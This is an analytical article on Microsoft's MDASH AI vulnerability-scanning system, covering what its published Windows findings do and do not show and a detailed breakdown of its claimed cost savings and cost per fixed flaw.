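In July, Microsoft described how the Windows team runs the system at this scale. The team set up dedicated cloud infrastructure with two pipelines. The first scans important components and has models from several families debate each finding. The second, built specifically for Windows, tries to prove the findings that survive, and only those with the highest confidence go to the engineers. Microsoft says it scans "critical binaries", but presumably means their source code, since MDASH works from source code.

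Microsoft hasn't said how many findings enter either pipeline or how many come out, so outsiders can't tell how many real flaws this filtering might discard.

The Windows security team says MDASH lets it hunt for vulnerabilities across Windows in "much higher depth" than before. Microsoft's interview with Kim contains a similar claim, that Windows developers found flaws significantly faster once they started using the system. Both statements come from people close to the work, but neither includes before or after figures.

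### What the lists leave out

The CVE lists are good evidence that MDASH helps find real, previously unknown flaws in code that specialists have reviewed heavily. They don't show how efficiently it does so, because Microsoft has published only the successes.

One missing number is how many findings people had to reject, which can't be inferred from the published list of flaws. Suppose each report takes an engineer an hour to check. Checking would have taken four working days if the 16 flaws from May came from 32 reports, but 200 days if they came from 1,600.

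The second case is plausible for AI agents in general. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that searched for memory errors in Windows drivers using code reconstructed from the compiled programs. They found several real vulnerabilities, but most of their hypotheses were false positives. MDASH should do better because it has the original source code and several rounds of checking, but only Microsoft knows how much better.

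Microsoft also hasn't said how many hours its researchers spent choosing targets, writing plugins and examining findings. The Windows attack specialists who worked on the May flaws find vulnerabilities for a living, so they might have found some of these without MDASH. A fair comparison would give two similar teams the same component and the same number of weeks, but let only one use MDASH.

The amount of code scanned is also unknown. If Microsoft scanned only the six components where the sixteen flaws were found, that would suggest MDASH finds flaws in almost every component it scans. If Microsoft scanned 500 components and found nothing in the other 494, the result would be much harder to interpret, because those components might have no flaws or MDASH might have missed them.

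Windows certainly still has flaws to find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* reports that agents found 146 defects in an unmodified Windows kernel that were still there after nine more months of updates. The researchers gave the agents no hints about where to look and counted only defects they could reproduce. The paper appeared in November 2026, so those nine months probably overlapped with Microsoft's use of MDASH on the kernel. Some of the defects may not be security problems, and Microsoft may already have known about others and been preparing fixes.

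Microsoft could estimate how many flaws MDASH misses by comparing its findings with those of outside researchers. Suppose that over the same period MDASH finds 40 flaws in a driver, outside researchers find 30, and 10 are on both lists. MDASH has then found a third of the flaws the researchers found. If its 40 are also a third of all the flaws in the driver, there are about 120 in total. MDASH and the researchers have found 60 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain to be found.

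This method, called capture–recapture, works best when every flaw is equally easy to find and the searches are independent. In practice, both groups would probably find the easiest flaws, making the overlap too large and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Even a rough estimate would be useful, though, and the response center already handles reports from both Microsoft's teams and outsiders.

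More is known about MDASH's work on Linux, where people outside Microsoft judged the reports. According to Zhang, the researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. For Windows, Microsoft has not published the number of reports or a similar count of exploits.

### Reports from preview customers

Preview customers run MDASH on code that Microsoft didn't write, so they could fill some of these gaps. So far, most public comments come from executives at Accenture, PwC and Insight, quoted in Microsoft's *Partners engaged in shaping AI security*. Accenture's chief information security officer finds the early signals "compelling" but describes the technology as "still emerging". Insight's security chief calls the company's early experience "encouraging".

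These comments suggest interest in MDASH but don't show how well it works. Microsoft chose the partners and published their remarks, and all three companies do business with Microsoft. Figures from even one customer for reports received, flaws confirmed and hours spent would be much more informative.

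## What is known about cost

Microsoft's main published cost figure for MDASH compares two versions of the system. According to Suleyman and Gallot, MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 costs 50% less than Microsoft's best previous configuration, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 codex. In its July post on Project Perception, Microsoft says the saving is "almost 50%" compared with the configuration then on the market.

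Microsoft has also made the claim more loosely. Suleyman and Gallot begin their post by promising world-class performance at "50% of the cost of leading models", and Microsoft uses the same phrase on the model's product page. Two days after the launch, Suleyman wrote that the system beat Mythos by 12 points at 50% of the cost.

The 50% is probably the saving over the old version of MDASH, though most readers would take it to mean half the cost of Mythos. None of these posts gives Mythos's cost, token use or number of attempts per task. Even the old configuration didn't use only leading models, since it included GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, as well as GPT-5.4, which was arguably a leading one.

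A system with many agents can easily cost more than a single model, even after its cost is halved. For example, if the old MDASH cost four times as much per task as Mythos, the new one would still cost twice as much.

Microsoft also doesn't define "cost". It could mean the list price of the tokens, or what Microsoft pays for chips and access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft could have measured the saving on CyberGym or on scans of ordinary code, which need much more searching. It didn't publish the old configuration's score beside its cost either. If that score was close to June's 96.55%, the cost per solved task also fell by about half.

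ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Deploys Codename MDASH AI Scanning Tool for Government* reports a similar claim from September, when Phillips said that Microsoft's newest model should roughly halve the cost of a scan. The article also gives MDASH's CyberGym score as 96.55, but that score predates the small model, so the score and the saving may not describe the same setup.

### What drives the cost of a scan

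Suleyman and Gallot call token cost "the real constraint for defenders". A million lines of C come to about 10 million tokens, at ten tokens a line. If 20 agents each read all of it once, the models process 200 million tokens, and a second pass doubles that. Leaving out agents that are irrelevant to the code reduces the total.

The price per token varies enormously. TrustList gives list prices for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, the model due to replace the current one from mid-December, and for a larger rival that Microsoft used as a comparison:

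| Price per million tokens | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Larger rival on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

At these prices, processing 200 million input tokens costs $20 with the small model and $2,000 with the large one. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so a model that generates long reasoning before each answer is expensive even if its input is short.

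Agents also read the same text repeatedly. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness normally has to resend the earlier conversation each time an agent uses a tool. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and each later request adds 2,000, the 20th request contains 58,000 tokens and all 20 together contain 780,000.

Caching makes this cheaper because the provider stores its processing of the earlier text and charges less when the same text is sent again. If everything the agent has already read is cached, its input costs about 1.3 cents instead of 7.8 cents on MAI Cyber 2 Flash, and $1.30 instead of $7.80 on the rival. One model can't use another's cache, so when MDASH gives a finding to a different model for debate, that model has to process the code from the beginning.

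The cost of the debate depends on how many findings the auditors produce. If two personas are each called three times on each of 1,000 findings, the debate takes 6,000 requests. False alarms add to this cost even if no engineer ever reads about them.

The prove stage also has to build and run programs, but the processor time may be a small part of the cost. TrendAI reports using 235 CPU-hours and about $6,000 in model fees to reproduce CyberGym's flaws. At an assumed five cents per CPU-hour, the processor time would cost about $12. A program that won't build can still be expensive, because an agent may use a lot of tokens trying to work out why.

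### Why the small model costs less to run

A provider's cost per token is roughly the hourly cost of its chips divided by the number of tokens they process in an hour. Suppose two H100 chips cost $3 an hour each and together process 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour for $6, or about 17 cents per million.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so a dense model of the same size would need about 27 times as much arithmetic. If the dense model were slower by the same factor, it would cost about $4.50 to process a million tokens on the same chips. The real difference may be smaller, because moving data in and out of memory also limits speed.

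Older chips like the H100 usually cost less per hour but are slower, so they reduce the cost per token only if their hourly price is lower by a larger percentage than their speed. Using them also lets Microsoft keep its newest chips for models that won't run well on anything else.

Suleyman says Microsoft's own models have cut graphics chip costs by 50–90% in many cases. For example, the company's voice model cut these costs by up to 89% in its contact centre product. MDASH's 50% saving is at the bottom of that range, which is unsurprising because it still sends its hardest tasks to GPT-5.4.

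### Where the remaining money goes

A simple calculation shows how much those hard tasks could matter. Set the average cost of a task in the old configuration at 1, so the new average is 0.5. Assume that the small model does 90% of the tasks, the most Microsoft designed it for, and that GPT-5.4 does the hard tenth at the same cost as before. If a hard task costs *h* and one of the small model's tasks costs *s*, then:

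0.9*s* + 0.1*h* = 0.5

Microsoft has not published *h*, so the values in the left-hand column are assumptions:

| Cost of a hard task | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, with the small model | GPT-5.4's share of the new bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 80% |

The same 50% saving could therefore come from a small model that costs a little under half as much as the models it replaced, or from one that costs a sixth as much. If hard tasks cost no more than average, most of the money still goes to the small model, and a cheaper version of it would cut the bill substantially. If hard tasks cost four times the average, even a free small model would cut the remaining bill by only 20%. Microsoft would then save more by making the hard tasks shorter or sending fewer of them to GPT-5.4.

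Under these assumptions, a hard task can cost at most 5, because at that cost the hard tenth of tasks would use up the whole new budget. The lower rows seem more likely than the first, since hard tasks tend to need more attempts and longer reasoning. But if the small model did only 70% of the tasks, a hard task could cost at most about 1.67.

Microsoft may have hoped to scan more code as well as spend less on each scan. Weston told Axios that the company built the model to reduce the cost of scanning large repositories, and Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* lists "broader coverage across millions of lines of code" among its uses. A customer who uses a 50% saving to scan twice as much code will pay the same as before.

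### The November comparison with a rival

In November, Microsoft published a more direct comparison between its new model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, and a larger model from another company. TrustList reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in CyberGym-E2E, the newer benchmark that covers everything from finding a flaw to patching it. The larger model, running with half the reasoning budget, succeeded on 91.5%. Microsoft put its own model's cost per task at under 2% of the larger model's.

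The list prices make that plausible. MAI Cyber 2 Flash costs 1% as much per token in every category, so if it cost just under 2% as much per task, it would have used almost twice as many tokens. That would fit its larger reasoning budget.

The scores are less informative than the cost because a gap of 0.8 points is only six or seven tasks. That count is based on 813 of the 905 tasks, since Microsoft left out 92 that overlapped with its training data. TrustList doesn't name the rival. It notes that Microsoft's figures describe the cost of an offline evaluation, not what a customer pays.

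This comparison concerns a newer model, so it can't confirm the July claim about Mythos. It also doesn't mean that MDASH will soon cost a fiftieth as much as it does now. If MDASH still sends its hardest tasks to a large model, the cost of those tasks will limit the saving, as in the last row of the table above.

### What comparable systems cost

Other published costs cover different kinds of work, so they are hard to compare:

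| System | Published cost | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|
| AESIR, TrendAI | About $6,000 in model fees, plus 235 CPU-hours | Reproducing about 1,460 known flaws in CyberGym |
| AESIR's AI agent | About $6 and 18 minutes | One CyberGym task |
| Finalists in DARPA's 2025 competition | About $152 on average | One competition task |

TrendAI's total comes to about $4.10 per reproduced flaw, much less than DARPA's $152. But DARPA's finalists used older models and had to find the flaws without a description and then repair them.

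TrendAI's reported total also leaves little money for failed attempts. The company solved about 30% of the tasks without a language model, so its agents solved roughly 1,020. At $6 each, these solutions alone would cost about $6,100, slightly more than the total for all 60 rounds of development. Either many tasks cost much less than $6, or the total leaves out some of the failed attempts.

TrendAI's way of keeping costs down could be useful in MDASH's prove stage. AESIR tries fuzzing and its stored inputs first, which takes under two minutes, and calls an AI agent only when they fail. TrendAI says sending every task to the most capable model would cost three to four times more than necessary.

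Solving 30% of the tasks at no cost can't explain a saving that large unless those tasks would have been the most expensive ones. Some of the saving presumably comes from using cheaper models on other tasks. TrendAI also says the cost of scanning each additional project approaches zero, but that seems unlikely for a program with an unfamiliar file format.

### Cost per fixed flaw

There seems to be no public figure for the price of an MDASH scan, or for the cost per line of code or per confirmed flaw. The cost of human review of the findings is also missing, and may well exceed the cost of the tokens.

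The open-source pilot run by GitHub and Microsoft allows a rough estimate of the cost of checking. Checking took two days for each of the six projects, which adds up to 12 working days if that was the whole team's combined time, or 84 if each of the seven researchers spent two days on every project. At an assumed $1,000 per working day, checking cost about $120 to $850 for each of the 99 reports, or about $220 to $1,530 for each of the 55 flaws fixed by mid-November. These figures exclude time spent by GitHub's own researchers and the maintainers.

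A low price per scan can therefore be misleading. Imagine two scanners that each find the same ten real flaws in a program. It costs $100 to check a report and $1,000 to repair a flaw:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the scan | $500 | $5,000 |
| Checking the reports | $20,000 (200 reports) | $2,000 (20 reports) |
| Repairing ten flaws | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per fixed flaw | $3,050 | $1,700 |

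Scanner A costs a tenth as much to run, but almost twice as much per fixed flaw. Halving the cost of its scan would save only $25 per fixed flaw. Reducing its reports from 200 to 100 would save $1,000, as long as those 100 still included the ten real flaws.

Counting fixed flaws makes sense because a confirmed flaw leaves users exposed until it is repaired. If the program's owners repaired only five of the ten flaws, Scanner B's cost per fixed flaw would rise from $1,700 to $2,400, because the company would still have paid the full cost of scanning and checking.

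Cost per fixed flaw treats all flaws as equal, so at the same total cost, a scanner that found 50 trivial mistakes would look better than one that found a single way to take over a server. The cost per flaw also tends to rise as code improves, because there are fewer flaws left to find. For the figure to be meaningful, Microsoft would need to publish it separately for each severity level, and say what kind of code it scanned and how heavily people had already reviewed that code.
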